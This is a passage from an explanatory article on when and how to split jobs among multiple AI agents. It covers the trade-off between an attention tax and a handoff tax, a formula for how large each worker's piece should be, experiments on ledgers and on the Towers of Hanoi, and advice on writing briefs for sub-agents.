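where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer that the text didn't contain. If P(C) and P(M) are the lowest possible chances of error for someone who sees only C or only M, it follows that

P(C) ≤ P(M)

Someone with the full context could write the same messages as the group of agents, then read only those messages and answer exactly as the group would, so the best method that uses the full context must be at least as good as the group. The group can do equally well if its messages keep everything that matters. In the contract-review tool, for example, if a note had included the name "file_data", the coding sub-agent would not have been at a disadvantage on that point.

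According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a related proof in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) shows that a network of agents can't beat a central decision-maker with the same information unless new information comes in from outside. Under one standard way of scoring forecasts, the loss from communication equals the information about the answer that the full context contains but the messages leave out.

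Both proofs are about the best possible use of the information. Tran and Kiela assume that the single agent uses its context perfectly, and the decision-maker that Ao and colleagues describe can take in unlimited information, but real models have limits. In a test described in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a small model, gpt-oss-20b, solved arithmetic problems preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text. It got the arithmetic right about as often as without the extra text, but it left out the required answer line in 25.5% of its replies. Without the extra text, it never left the line out.

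If an agent uses only a damaged version of its context, the inequality no longer shows whether the agent or the group will do better. The theorem compares the messages with the full context, and a good set of messages may contain more usable information than the part of a long record that the agent uses.

Other researchers have proved results that seem to favour groups, but in one of them the gain comes from repetition rather than from dividing the job. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes a model by Tang and colleagues in which several agents attempt every step and another picks the best answer. Suppose each agent is right 90% of the time, three agents make independent mistakes, and the picker always recognises a correct answer. The group then completes 20 steps without an error 98% of the time, compared with 12% for one agent. One agent that could try each step three times with the same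 picker would do just as well.

Tran and Kiela also tested their prediction with questions that require several linked facts. They gave each method the same limit on *thinking tokens*, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions:

| Method | 1,000 thinking tokens | 10,000 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.8% | 42.6% |
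| Steps divided among agents in sequence | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Sub-questions divided among parallel agents | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Agents with different roles, each given the whole question | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Two agents that answer and then debate | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Several full answers, with a judge choosing one | 33.3% | 42.0% |

With the higher limit, the methods in which each agent worked on the whole question scored almost as well as the single agent, while the two that divided the question stayed about three to four points behind. This suggests that dividing the question caused the lasting loss, and that the other methods had scored lower mainly because they split a small budget.

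On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a sequence of agents. The sequence considered more people, places and other possible answers, which sometimes helped it find one the single agent had missed. But it also drifted away from the question, which helps explain why it got fewer right overall. In 23 of the 124 cases, it found the right answer along the way and then failed to give it.

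Division helped when Tran and Kiela damaged the context badly enough. The single agent was still ahead when they replaced 30% of the words or word fragments at random, but the sequence of agents was clearly better when they replaced 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead but didn't reverse it. Clutter alone is therefore a weaker reason to divide a job than this argument might suggest, at least for short questions. The single agent also did worse on average when the limit was only 100 thinking tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for useful reasoning.

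### Where dividing the work helped and where it hurt

Short questions with a definite answer don't test the situations in which Anthropic recommends several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with four kinds of group on longer jobs that required agents to use tools. In some groups the agents worked separately, in others they talked to each other or reported to an orchestrator. Every group had the same total number of turns as the single agent, so each member had fewer. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of group changed the average success rate, relative to one agent:

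| Type of job | Worst group | Best group |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Work at a computer's command line | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing faults in software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in the game *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with an orchestrator and sub-agents, a relative increase of about 81%. In *Minecraft*, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% when agents worked separately, a relative decrease of about 70%.

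The records show why dividing the *Minecraft* jobs went badly. To make a wall from a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. An orchestrator split this among three agents, asking one to look up the recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to make the wall. The first two tasks were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the materials. In longer plans, each move also changes the materials available for the next, so dividing the plan almost always separates steps that depend on each other. For the financial questions, several agents could search different sources at the same time, while a single agent searched them one by one and often didn't look widely enough.

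Kim and colleagues also found that groups tended to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If that held in general, division would become less worthwhile as models improved. But the jobs where single agents did worst, finance (35%) and web research (32%), are also easy to divide. Single agents scored 57% on the *Minecraft* jobs and 63% on office tasks. With so few types of job, it is hard to tell how much the benefit of groups depends on the agents' ability and how much on the work itself. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are also about a year old, so the 45% figure shouldn't be used as a fixed threshold.

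Kim and colleagues report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 when an orchestrator checked their results. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. The share of jobs that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3. Having an orchestrator check results still seems useful.

Their statistical model explained only 37% of the variation in performance, but it picked the best arrangement in 87% of the cases they held back to test it. It is therefore better at choosing between arrangements than at predicting how well each one will work.

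Jwalapuram and colleagues tested whether a good division can help even when automatic ones don't. They wrote 588 problems, each with tables showing share prices over 30 days and the transactions of two to six investors. The agent has to work out the dates on which each investor could have reached a certain profit, then say who could have done so first or last.

The obvious place to cut this job is between investors. Each investor's profit so far determines the price needed on the last transaction, and that price determines the possible dates, so these steps should stay together. One investor's dates don't affect another's, and someone needs to compare them only at the end.

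The researchers divided the job this way. One agent read the question and wrote down the names, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. For each investor, another agent found the relevant prices, and a third did the calculations using only those prices. Ordinary code sent out the tasks and compared the final dates. The agent doing the calculations never had to deal with the price tables, much as Parnas's modules never had to deal with how the program stored its lines.

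The baseline was a single agent that answered five times and took the most common answer. The expert division raised GPT-5's accuracy from 57.0% to 96.5% and cost only about 16% more. A smaller open model, GPT-OSS-120B, improved from 26.1% to 36.1%. A good division can't help much if the workers can't do the pieces. GPT-4o, for example, only went from 22.1% to 22.6% because it still made mistakes when finding prices and doing the calculations.

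This is strong evidence that dividing a job in the right place can work, but the 39.5-point gain for GPT-5 has more than one possible cause. The expert version used code for the final comparison, and the single agent did not. Jwalapuram and colleagues also designed the problems to suit division and knew their structure when they designed the agents. It is unclear how much a shorter context helped, because they estimate the average problem at about 4,300 tokens in one place and describe more than 50,000 in another. It would be useful to test a single agent that has the same code and works through the investors one at a time.

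They also tried six systems that organise groups of agents automatically. On these problems, only three of the results were significantly better than the single agent's. The largest gain was 6.6 percentage points, at five times the cost. One system reduced GPT-5's accuracy to 20.2%, and another reduced it to 33.8% while costing about 19 times as much as the single agent. The automatic systems could also have divided the work by investor, so having many agents available was not enough.

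Often the automatic systems had hardly divided the work at all. One was supposed to discover new ways of organising agents, but half of its 14 final designs only asked the same question three times and combined the answers. Another gave its agents titles such as "Theoretical Physicist" and "Molecular Chemist" for a set of difficult science questions. GPT-4o scored 53.4% with those titles and 54.4% when every agent was called "Assistant". Anyone judging a plan for ten specialists can try the same substitution on a few sample jobs. If the results stay the same, the specialist titles are probably adding nothing, and the next comparison should be with one agent with the same budget.

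## Calculating how large each piece should be

After finding good places to divide a job, an orchestrator still has to decide how many of them to use. Smaller pieces put less text in each worker's context window, which lowers the attention tax, but each extra piece adds a handoff and its handoff tax. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Akshit Anchan and Nayonika Sen derive a short formula for the best compromise. It applies to chains of steps where each step is either right or wrong and one wrong step spoils the result. It does not account for a worker who gets every fact right but misjudges which one matters.

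### Adding up the chances of failure

Anchan and Sen's example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. Its instructions take up 1,000 tokens and each transaction adds 400. Its context window therefore holds 5,000 tokens at the tenth transaction and 41,000 at the hundredth.

The chance of getting the whole ledger right is the chance of getting each step right, multiplied together. Sums are easier to work with than products, so Anchan and Sen measure each step by its *log-loss*,

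g = −ln(1 − ε)

where ε is the chance that the step fails and ln is the natural logarithm. Log-losses add up where probabilities multiply. A step that fails 1% of the time has a log-loss of about 0.01, so 20 such steps have a total of about 0.20. The chance that all 20 succeed is e^−0.20, or 82%.

In the example, log-loss rises in a straight line with the amount of text in the window:

g = 0.002 + 0.000005 × tokens

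The second number is λ, the loss per token of context. With these invented figures, the agent fails about 1% of the time on the first transaction, 5% on the 22nd and 19% on the hundredth. The handoff tax, h, is 0.02, so each handoff does about as much harm as an extra step with a 2% chance of failure.

### The best number of steps per worker

Suppose each worker does m steps, and each step adds k tokens. On its second step a worker carries k tokens left over from the first, on its third step 2k, and so on. The average over all its steps is k(m − 1)/2 tokens, which costs λk(m − 1)/2 in log-loss per step. The worker also pays for one handoff, which comes to h/m per step. The total to keep small is

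λk(m − 1)/2 + h/m

Larger pieces increase the first part and reduce the second. The total is lowest where one more step per worker would raise the first part exactly as fast as it lowered the second, which happens when λk/2 = h/m². Solving for m gives the best number of steps per worker in a long job:

m* = √(2h / λk)

For the ledger, this is √(0.04 / 0.002), or about 4.5 transactions. The next table applies the full version of the model to a ledger of 100 transactions, with a 300-token note at each handoff:

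| Transactions per worker | Handoffs | Total log-loss | Chance that the whole ledger is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3.03 | 5% |
| 2 | 49 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 1.82 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.12 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 3.00 | 5% |
| 100 (one agent) | 0 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

Pieces that are half or twice the best size do only somewhat worse, so rough estimates of h and λ are often good enough. Giving the whole ledger to one agent would not work here.

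Even at the best size, the ledger usually comes out wrong. If handoffs caused no errors and each worker took a single transaction, the chance of success would still be only 35%, because fresh workers with short windows make mistakes too. The 0.002 in the equation for g accounts for some of those mistakes, but it doesn't appear in the formula for m*. So a worker that is generally more careful will do better at every size, but the best size stays the same unless h, λ or k changes.

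The formula balances a benefit against a loss, much as Becker and Murphy's formula does for the best team size. If λ is zero, a full context window does no harm and handoffs bring only losses, so one agent should do everything, which is consistent with the single-agent theorems.

If better notes halve h to 0.01, the best size falls from about 4.5 transactions to 3.2. The best size varies with the square root of h, so h would have to fall to a quarter of its old value to halve the best size.

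### How long a job must be before division pays

Anchan and Sen also compare a single agent with the finest possible division, one transaction per worker. In a ledger of L transactions, the single agent carries an average of kL/2 tokens of earlier work after its first step. Each one-step worker carries a note of s tokens instead and pays the handoff tax. The one-step workers do better when

λkL/2 > h + λs

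With a 300-token note, L must exceed 21.5, so one-step workers overtake the single agent at 22 transactions, or at 12 if h is halved.

One transaction per worker is a poor size for this ledger, though. By the same equations, dividing the work into five transactions per worker does better than a single agent once there are eight or more transactions. An experiment that compares a single agent with the finest possible division can therefore make dividing the work look worse than it is.

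The formula for m* is unreliable for short jobs because the last worker's piece may be much smaller than the others. Anchan and Sen give a four-step example in which the formula recommends about three steps per worker. Giving three steps to one worker and the last step to another results in a log-loss of 0.114, compared with 0.100 for a single agent doing all four. For a short job, adding up the losses for each possible piece size is safer.

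Real curves also bend. Suppose the single agent's log-loss per step rises at first and then levels off. One-step workers may never catch up with the single agent, because no single step adds more loss than a handoff would. But a worker who takes several steps needs only one handoff and avoids the single agent's extra loss on all of them. In one case, one-step workers never overtook the single agent within 2,000 steps, while two-step workers first did so at 26 steps.

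### How long the handoff note should be

A longer note preserves more information, which lowers h, but the next worker has to carry it through every step. Anchan and Sen's rule for one-step workers is to lengthen the note until one more token would reduce h by λ. A worker with m steps carries the note m times, so by the same reasoning each added token has to reduce h by m times as much.

For example, suppose that adding 100 tokens to a note in the ledger example lowers h by 0.003, or 0.00003 per token. With five steps per worker, each token offsets 5 × 0.000005, or 0.000025, of that gain, so the addition is just worth making. If the next 100 tokens lower h by only 0.001, or 0.00001 per token, they are not worth adding.

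The rule assumes that each extra token helps a little less than the one before. But a note can be useless until it is long enough to include one essential fact. In the contract-review tool, no amount of general description would have replaced the name "file_data". An orchestrator that stopped lengthening its notes as soon as extra tokens began to help less could stop just before adding such a fact.

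### The ledger experiment

Anchan and Sen tested their model with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. They generated 100 ledgers at each of three lengths (20, 50 and 100 transactions) and padded every transaction to about 400 tokens. Some transactions depended on earlier ones. For example, a release returned money that had been put on hold three to twelve steps earlier, but identified the hold only by its number.

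One agent worked through each ledger alone. In the divided version, a new agent took over after every five transactions, starting from its predecessor's note. The note was supposed to contain the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. The table shows how often the final balance was exactly right:

| Transactions | One agent | Five transactions per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
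| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's error rate rose from 2.7% of steps when its context window held fewer than 2,000 tokens to 71% when it held more than 36,000.

Some of those errors occurred because replies were cut off at the token limit, which happened in 5.1% of the single agent's calls and 0.13% of the divided agents' calls. The divided version still did better when Anchan and Sen excluded every ledger with a cut-off reply, although this left only 12 ledgers of 100 transactions.

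Anchan and Sen also used the model to predict the results. Percentage fees complicated the prediction because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong. They therefore predicted how often all transactions other than these fees would be right and every note would carry the balance forward unchanged. For the divided version, they predicted 61%, 27% and 7% at the three lengths, and observed 69%, 24% and 11%.

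That is a good match for such a simple model, and the predictions used no results from the divided runs. But Anchan and Sen settled the details of the analysis after all the runs, so they had more freedom than if they had published the predictions first. The single agent's results also matched, but that is weaker evidence because its own runs supplied the curve.

In the model, dividing the work starts to improve results at 10 transactions, with a plausible range of 6 to 27. The shortest ledgers in the experiment had 20 transactions, and division always did better, so the results can't confirm the prediction that a single agent does better on short jobs.

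The estimate of h is also very uncertain. It was 0.036 with notes of the length used in the experiment, but the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.18. With the measured λ of about 0.000008, the central estimate gives a best size of 4.8 transactions, close to the five that Anchan and Sen had chosen beforehand. The best size would be about 11 at the top of the interval and one if h were zero.

The experiment shows the benefit of starting with a fresh context window, which doesn't require several agents. A single agent could do the same thing by writing itself a note and clearing its history after every five transactions, and the two cases are identical in the model.

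Starting afresh also reduced the amount of reading. At 100 transactions, the single agent processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger because it reread its growing history at every step, while the divided agents processed about 200,000. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) proves that a correct division lowers the total cost of context if the orchestrator knows all the steps in advance. Repeating the background for each sub-agent, as *Subagents vs Agent Skills* describes, raises that cost. Which effect is larger depends on the job. Dividing a long chain of steps avoids a lot of rereading, while giving ten short questions to ten sub-agents mostly adds ten copies of the background.

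### Forgetting the instruction

The value of λ depends on what counts as a failure. In the irrelevant-text pilot mentioned earlier, gpt-oss-20b's arithmetic stayed accurate, but the model often left out the required answer line. At the greatest length, 51 replies lacked the line, and 47 of those had the right number.

λ is close to zero if a person reads the replies, so there is no reason to divide the work. It is clearly positive, at least in long windows, if a program reads them and rejects any reply without the answer line. The instruction about the answer line was at the beginning, far from the problem. Repeating it beside the problem might prevent many of these rejections without dividing the work, though Anchan and Sen did not test this.

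In the pilot, losses stayed fairly low until about 27,000 tokens and then rose steeply, although the location of this bend is only approximate. The square-root formula doesn't suit a curve like this. A handoff before the bend gains nothing, so each worker should take as many steps as fit below it. At 400 tokens per step, a single agent reaches the bend at step 67, but at 2,000 tokens per step, which is common when agents use tools that return a lot of text, it reaches the bend at step 14.

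### A million steps at one step per worker

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, divided a job as finely as possible. The job was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

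Their system, MAKER, made at least three fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call gave the model the overall strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new arrangement. MAKER accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. It discarded replies that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more often incorrect. All of the million moves were correct.

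Voting makes this possible. Let p be the chance that one call is right, and v the lead in votes that an answer needs. If all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right move with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^v)

Suppose p is 99%. Without voting, the chance of a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 34%, and a lead of four raises it to about 99%. The required lead grows very slowly as the job gets longer, which is why the method was practical for Meyerson and colleagues.

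Voting is another reason to keep pieces small. If each call produced many moves, two answers would count as the same vote only if every move matched, which is rare for long answers. With p at 99% and the same required lead, ten moves per call would cost about 9% more than one move per call. A hundred would cost 2.7 times as much, and a thousand about 23,000 times as much.

This works only if handoffs lose almost nothing. With the ledger's h of 0.02, a million handoffs would reduce the chance of success to e^−20,000, however good the voting was. Even if h were one in a million, the chance could not exceed about 35%.

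In the Towers of Hanoi, h can be almost zero because a worker needs only the strategy, the arrangement of the disks and the last move, not the thousands of moves before it. The complete state of the puzzle also fits in a few lines, so MAKER can pass it on without summarizing it.

In most jobs, no one can write down the complete state of the work. A programmer who takes over a project can read all the files and still not know why a colleague rejected the obvious design. Someone summarising part of a mystery novel doesn't know that the muddy boot will matter later. In both cases, someone has to choose what to pass on before knowing what later workers will need.

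The ledger is between these extremes. A later step could need only the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions, so a complete note was possible. But a language model wrote the notes, and one of the 100 test notes of that length failed to carry the balance forward correctly. Ordinary code could have kept the balance and the list of holds without such mistakes. An orchestrator that can describe the state exactly should probably let a program record it, which lowers h and makes smaller pieces worthwhile.

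Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy, so the workers only had to carry it out. The researchers present MAKER as a test of reliable execution and leave open which important problems can be divided the same way. Voting depends on workers making different mistakes. When Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, no move was wrong both times. But in the full run a few moves were strangely difficult, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Judging a report's conclusion is likely to produce many more shared mistakes than moving a disk.

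### When workers read different parts of a text

In the ledger and the puzzle, each worker continues from the last one. Often, workers read different parts of a long text at the same time, and a manager combines their answers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, divide the resulting losses into three kinds. *Task noise* is the loss from splitting up a text when the answer depends on several parts together. *Model noise* is the confusion that grows as each part gets longer. *Aggregator noise* is the loss from combining the partial answers badly.

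Each kind of noise reduces the score to a fraction of the best possible, and the fractions multiply. If they are 90%, 80% and 95%, the system reaches 68% of the best possible score. Task noise resembles the handoff tax, and model noise resembles the attention tax. Aggregator noise has no equivalent in Anchan and Sen's model, which has no final step for merging separate answers.

One of Xu and colleagues' tasks shows how aggregator noise arises. Suppose the manager needs the second-smallest number in a list. One worker has 3, 8 and 9, and another has 4, 5 and 7. If each returns the second-smallest number in its own part, the manager receives 8 and 5, and can't work out that the answer is 4. Each worker has to return its two smallest numbers instead.

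Xu and colleagues tried different sizes on texts of 128,000 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 70B. The measures differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column make sense:

| Tokens per piece | Naming a hidden character | Finding a number | Answering questions | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 47 | 44 | 16 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 50 | 55 | 23 |
| 8,000 | 7 | 50 | 56 | 28 |
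| 16,000 | 7 | 57 | 63 | 24 |
| 64,000 | 17 | 39 | 41 | 21 |
| 128,000 (whole text) | 18 | 9 | 56 | 19 |

Medium-sized pieces worked best for three of the tasks. Another task was to name a hidden character in a script, which required the model to infer who was speaking from clues scattered through many conversations. Larger pieces were generally better for that task, and the whole text was best. The question-answering scores are uneven, since the whole text did better than two halves, so small differences in the table mean little.

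Dividing a text well could make up for using a weaker model. GPT-4o mini found the right number 55% of the time with pieces of 32,000 tokens, while the stronger GPT-4o found it 33% of the time when it read the whole list. Current models handle long texts much better than either, so the sizes in the table are out of date. The difference between tasks should last longer, because some tasks depend on clues that are scattered through the text, however good the model is.

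Overlapping the pieces to reduce losses at the boundaries didn't help much in tests by Xu and colleagues. When neighbouring pieces of 16,000 tokens shared 1,000 tokens, the question-answering score fell from 63 to 54, and the score for naming characters stayed at 7. Although an overlap can preserve a sentence that a cut would otherwise split, it can't bring together two clues that are 50,000 tokens apart.

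### When workers need time to catch up

For people, the main drawback of a handoff is the time it takes. Lee and Makridis (2023), in *A Task-Interdependency Model Of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*, assume that each new worker has to spend time absorbing what earlier workers did. They express this time as a proportion, d, of the time the earlier work took. If d is 0, newcomers can start at once, and if d is 1, catching up takes as long as doing the earlier work again.

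Suppose a job takes ten hours, each worker has five hours, and d is the number of hours a new worker needs to catch up on each hour of work already done. If d is 0, two people finish the job. If d is about 0.38, the second person spends 1.9 hours catching up and does 3.1 hours of new work. The third spends 3.1 hours catching up and has just enough time to finish. If d is 1, the second person spends all five hours catching up, and so does everyone who follows.

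Adding people doesn't always solve this. If each worker has five hours and d is 0.38, progress stops once the group has done about 13 hours of work, because a newcomer then needs all five hours to catch up. In general, a group of equally skilled workers with t hours each can't finish an undivided job longer than t/d hours, however many people it has. Doubling each person's hours doubles that limit.

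Dividing the job into sub-tasks raises the limit only if workers can ignore most of the other sub-tasks. Suppose a 100-hour job consists of ten equal parts. If the parts are independent, the limit is ten times as high as for an undivided job. If the last part requires knowledge of the other nine, the worker who does it has to absorb all of them, so the limit does not rise.

Lee and Makridis also suggest a simple way to measure d. One person does a whole task in ten hours. On a similar task, one person does half in five hours and hands the rest to an equally skilled colleague, who takes eight hours. The colleague spent the extra three hours catching up with five hours of work, so d is 3/5, or 0.6. A manager can do this with two ordinary jobs, although one comparison could easily mislead if the tasks or the people aren't equal.

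This limit on time hardly applies to AI agents, which pay for catching up in reliability instead.

### Estimating the best size from a small trial

To find λ, the orchestrator has a single agent work through sample jobs with known answers and records how often steps fail with different amounts of text in the window. In the ledger experiment, leaving out fees, the agent failed on 2.1% of steps with up to 2,000 tokens and 4.9% with 4,000 to 6,000. The log-losses are 0.021 and 0.050, and the midpoints of the two ranges are 4,000 tokens apart. Dividing the difference of 0.029 by 4,000 gives a λ of about 0.000007. The curve was steeper at higher loads, so it is best to measure λ over the range that the workers will encounter.

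To find h, the orchestrator stops some jobs partway and runs the next few steps twice, once from the full history and once from a note. Anchan and Sen did this with 100 other ledgers. After twelve transactions, the agents completed the next five correctly 81% of the time when working from the history and 90% when working from the note.

The note seems to have had a negative cost, but this comparison mixes two effects. The agents with the full history also had longer windows, and the measured curve shows that this alone should have cost them 0.172 in log-loss. The calculation has to add that amount back:

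h = −ln(0.90) + ln(0.81) + 0.172

This comes to about 0.07, roughly twice the 0.036 that Anchan and Sen obtained by scoring the steps separately. The increase raises the best size only from about five transactions to between six and seven.

Narrowing Anchan and Sen's interval for h to 0.02 on either side of the estimate would take roughly fifty times as many ledgers. It is more practical to calculate a rough size with the formula, then test it against half and double that size on the same sample jobs.

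Xu and colleagues' results suggest how many samples such a test needs. They tried each piece size on a few random documents and chose the size with the highest score. Across three models and two tasks, using three documents per size led to the best possible score in only one of six cases, compared with four cases for five documents and five cases for ten documents. The trial documents were also used for the final scores, so a test for a new set of documents might need a few more.

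The formula uses the same value for every handoff, but some handoffs take more explaining than others. A ledger agent has more to pass on if it stops while three holds are open than if it stops when none are. If the formula gives about five transactions per piece, the orchestrator can treat that as an average and hand over after four or seven when that leaves less to explain.

### Why the best size changes as models improve

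A full context window harms some models more than others. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) asked models to solve several unrelated competition mathematics problems in one reply and scored only the last. All five open models they tested did worse as the number of earlier problems grew. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 held up better, but Golikov and colleagues tested them only with one problem and with four because of the expense. They describe the best sub-task size as an open question and suggest that it may depend on model size.

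Anchan and Sen predict that as models get better at handling long contexts, a single agent will be the better choice for increasingly long jobs. If λ in the ledger example were halved, the best size would rise from 4.5 to 6.3 transactions, and one-step workers would overtake a single agent at 42 transactions instead of 22.

Better models may also write better notes, which would lower h and favor smaller pieces. If h and λ both halved, the best size would stay the same, but dividing the job would matter less because both effects would be smaller. The best size therefore needs to be tested again for each new model. Five transactions per worker may have been about right for gpt-oss-20b, but a stronger model might handle a hundred-transaction ledger best in pieces of twenty, or as a single piece.

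## Briefing the workers and testing the assembled result

The best size for a piece depends partly on the brief, because a worker who knows more about the whole job can manage with a smaller piece of it. Rewriting a brief also takes less work than reorganising a job, so it makes sense to improve the brief before changing the size of the pieces.

### What to put in a brief

A worker needs to know what the whole job is for, how its own piece will be used and which decisions are already final. It also needs a definition of a serious problem, and a way to report that the task itself looks wrong. Here is a bare brief for the checker of claim 12 in the bus report:

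> Does the source below support this claim? "An electric bus saves £15,000 a year in running costs." Answer yes or no.

A careful checker will answer yes, and the council will buy buses that never earn back their extra price. A full brief might read:

> Check this claim against the source below: "An electric bus saves £15,000 a year in running costs." The claim is for a report that the council will use to decide whether to replace this town's diesel buses. The report argues that an electric bus costs £120,000 more than a diesel bus but saves £15,000 a year, so it pays for itself in eight years, four years before it wears out. The routes are final, and each of the town's buses covers 40,000 kilometres a year. Other people are checking the price and lifetime of the buses, so take those as given. Does the source give the £15,000 figure, and would the figure also hold for this town? List every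 condition in the source that differs from the town's or that you can't compare. A problem is serious if it could bring the saving below £10,000 a year, because the bus would then wear out before it had paid for itself. Give any other problem one line. If you can't judge the claim from this material, or if the question seems to miss the point, explain why and don't give a verdict.

With this brief, the checker can compare the mileages and see that the town would save only about £7,500, below the £10,000 threshold for a serious problem.

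The request to list conditions is probably the most useful line. If the orchestrator hadn't realised that mileage mattered and had left out the 40,000 kilometres, the checker could still report that the figure comes from buses that cover 80,000 kilometres a year. Anyone who knew the town's mileage would then see the problem. The request also helps with narrow attention, which neither extra background nor decontextualisation would fix.

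Much of this text can stay the same for all 40 checkers. The orchestrator has to write only the lines about how each claim is used and what is already known. For claim 3, which gives the date the bus service began, the line might be "This is background, and the recommendation does not depend on it." The checker for that claim would then report the wrong year as a small error.

Inviting an AI worker to raise any concerns may not be enough, because it can guess without recognising that it is guessing. Asking for something the worker can look up is safer. In the contract-review tool, the orchestrator could have told the coding sub-agent to list every field name in its program that did not appear in the brief. That list would have included the three guessed names.

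### Giving people a view of the whole

In *Context Trees* (2014), Verroios and Bernstein tested a way for crowd workers to judge parts of a story that none of them had read in full. Some workers summarise short sections, and others combine those summaries until one covers the whole story. Workers who rate individual scenes then see the broader summaries. Someone rating chapter 2 of a mystery can therefore know who the murderer is, and may recognise that a muddy boot in that chapter matters even if every summary left it out.

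Verroios and Bernstein also adjusted each scene's rating for the importance of the larger part that contained it. In a simplified version that multiplies the two ratings, a scene rated 9 out of 10 in a chapter rated 2 gets 18 points out of 100, while a scene rated 5 in a chapter rated 8 gets 40. In the example of ten reviewers and one bad chapter, the same adjustment would rank the clumsy captions below the serious problems.

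In tests of the method on a 4,000-word story and a 100-minute film, the workers' ratings were nearly as accurate as those of people who had seen the whole work, and much better than ratings of isolated sections. This suggests that a summary can replace the full text when someone has to judge importance. But while a summary usually includes a story's ending, it may omit the mileage behind one figure in a report.

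Somebody also has to spend time supplying the context. *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks* (Salehi, Teevan and colleagues, 2017) compared ways for a customer to inform the people working on a piece of writing. With an early draft, stating the biggest problem in the text took the customer little effort and was useful to the workers. With a later draft, highlighting passages, adding comments and answering questions helped more. An orchestrator can do the same, starting with one sentence about the main difficulty and adding detail once the workers have something to ask about.

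### Contracts and the original request

*Subagents vs Agent Skills* used 64 long tasks to compare two ways for AI agents to use *skills*, which are packages of written instructions for particular kinds of task. An agent can load a skill into its own context window, or a sub-agent can start with the skill in a fresh one. People had written the original skills, and most did not specify what the worker needed at the start or what it should return. With these skills, a single agent that loaded them did as well as one that used sub-agents, or better.

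The researchers then produced packages with *input-output contracts*, which specify both. In one example, a worker has to turn the results of a security scan into a list. The contract requires the scan report's location, the severity level to include and the columns the final table needs. The worker must return a list of records with eight named fields. With packages like this, sub-agents did better than a single agent that loaded the skills, and smaller models gained the most. An input-output contract for the contract-review tool would have included the name of the document field, so the orchestrator would have been less likely to leave out "file_data".

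The contracts may not be the only reason for the better results. The new packages also contained step-by-step procedures, which the researchers had based on successful attempts at the same tasks. An orchestrator with a new kind of job would have no such attempts to work from. Sub-agents also used considerably more tokens, and their advantage might shrink if the single agent could use as many.

The researchers also grouped skills under headings, so an agent chose a heading first and then a skill. One small model did best when the main agent chose the heading in its own context window and handed only the skill itself to a sub-agent. This seems sensible, because an agent needs to know about the whole job to choose the next step, but needs much less context to carry out a skill with a clear contract.

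A contract describes what passes between workers but doesn't have to explain why anyone wants it. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also tells workers the purpose. It divides long everyday jobs, such as updating a slide presentation with material from the web, into at most six subtasks that run in sequence. The prompt for each subtask contains the user's original request, the subtask itself and the results so far. It also warns the worker not to attempt the whole job, a sensible precaution when the prompt describes that job in full. Zheng and colleagues did not test the system without the original request in these prompts, so we can't tell from their results how much including it helps.

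### When more context gets in the way

A full brief should still be short, because irrelevant material can make a worker less reliable. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* added descriptions of tools that the tasks did not need, and accuracy fell as the number of unnecessary tools grew, although it fell more slowly with sub-agents. In the Go study, extra definitions from elsewhere in the program also made the reviews worse. As with handoff notes, an extra line belongs in a brief only if its benefit outweighs the harm it does over all the steps where the worker carries it.

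Relevant context can also bias a worker. If the checker of claim 12 learns that 39 colleagues have approved their claims, or that the mayor has already promised electric buses, it has a reason to approve that is unrelated to the source. The orchestrator should explain what depends on the answer, but not which answer anyone hopes for. It should also show a checker other verdicts on the same claim only after that checker has given its own, so that the verdicts stay independent.

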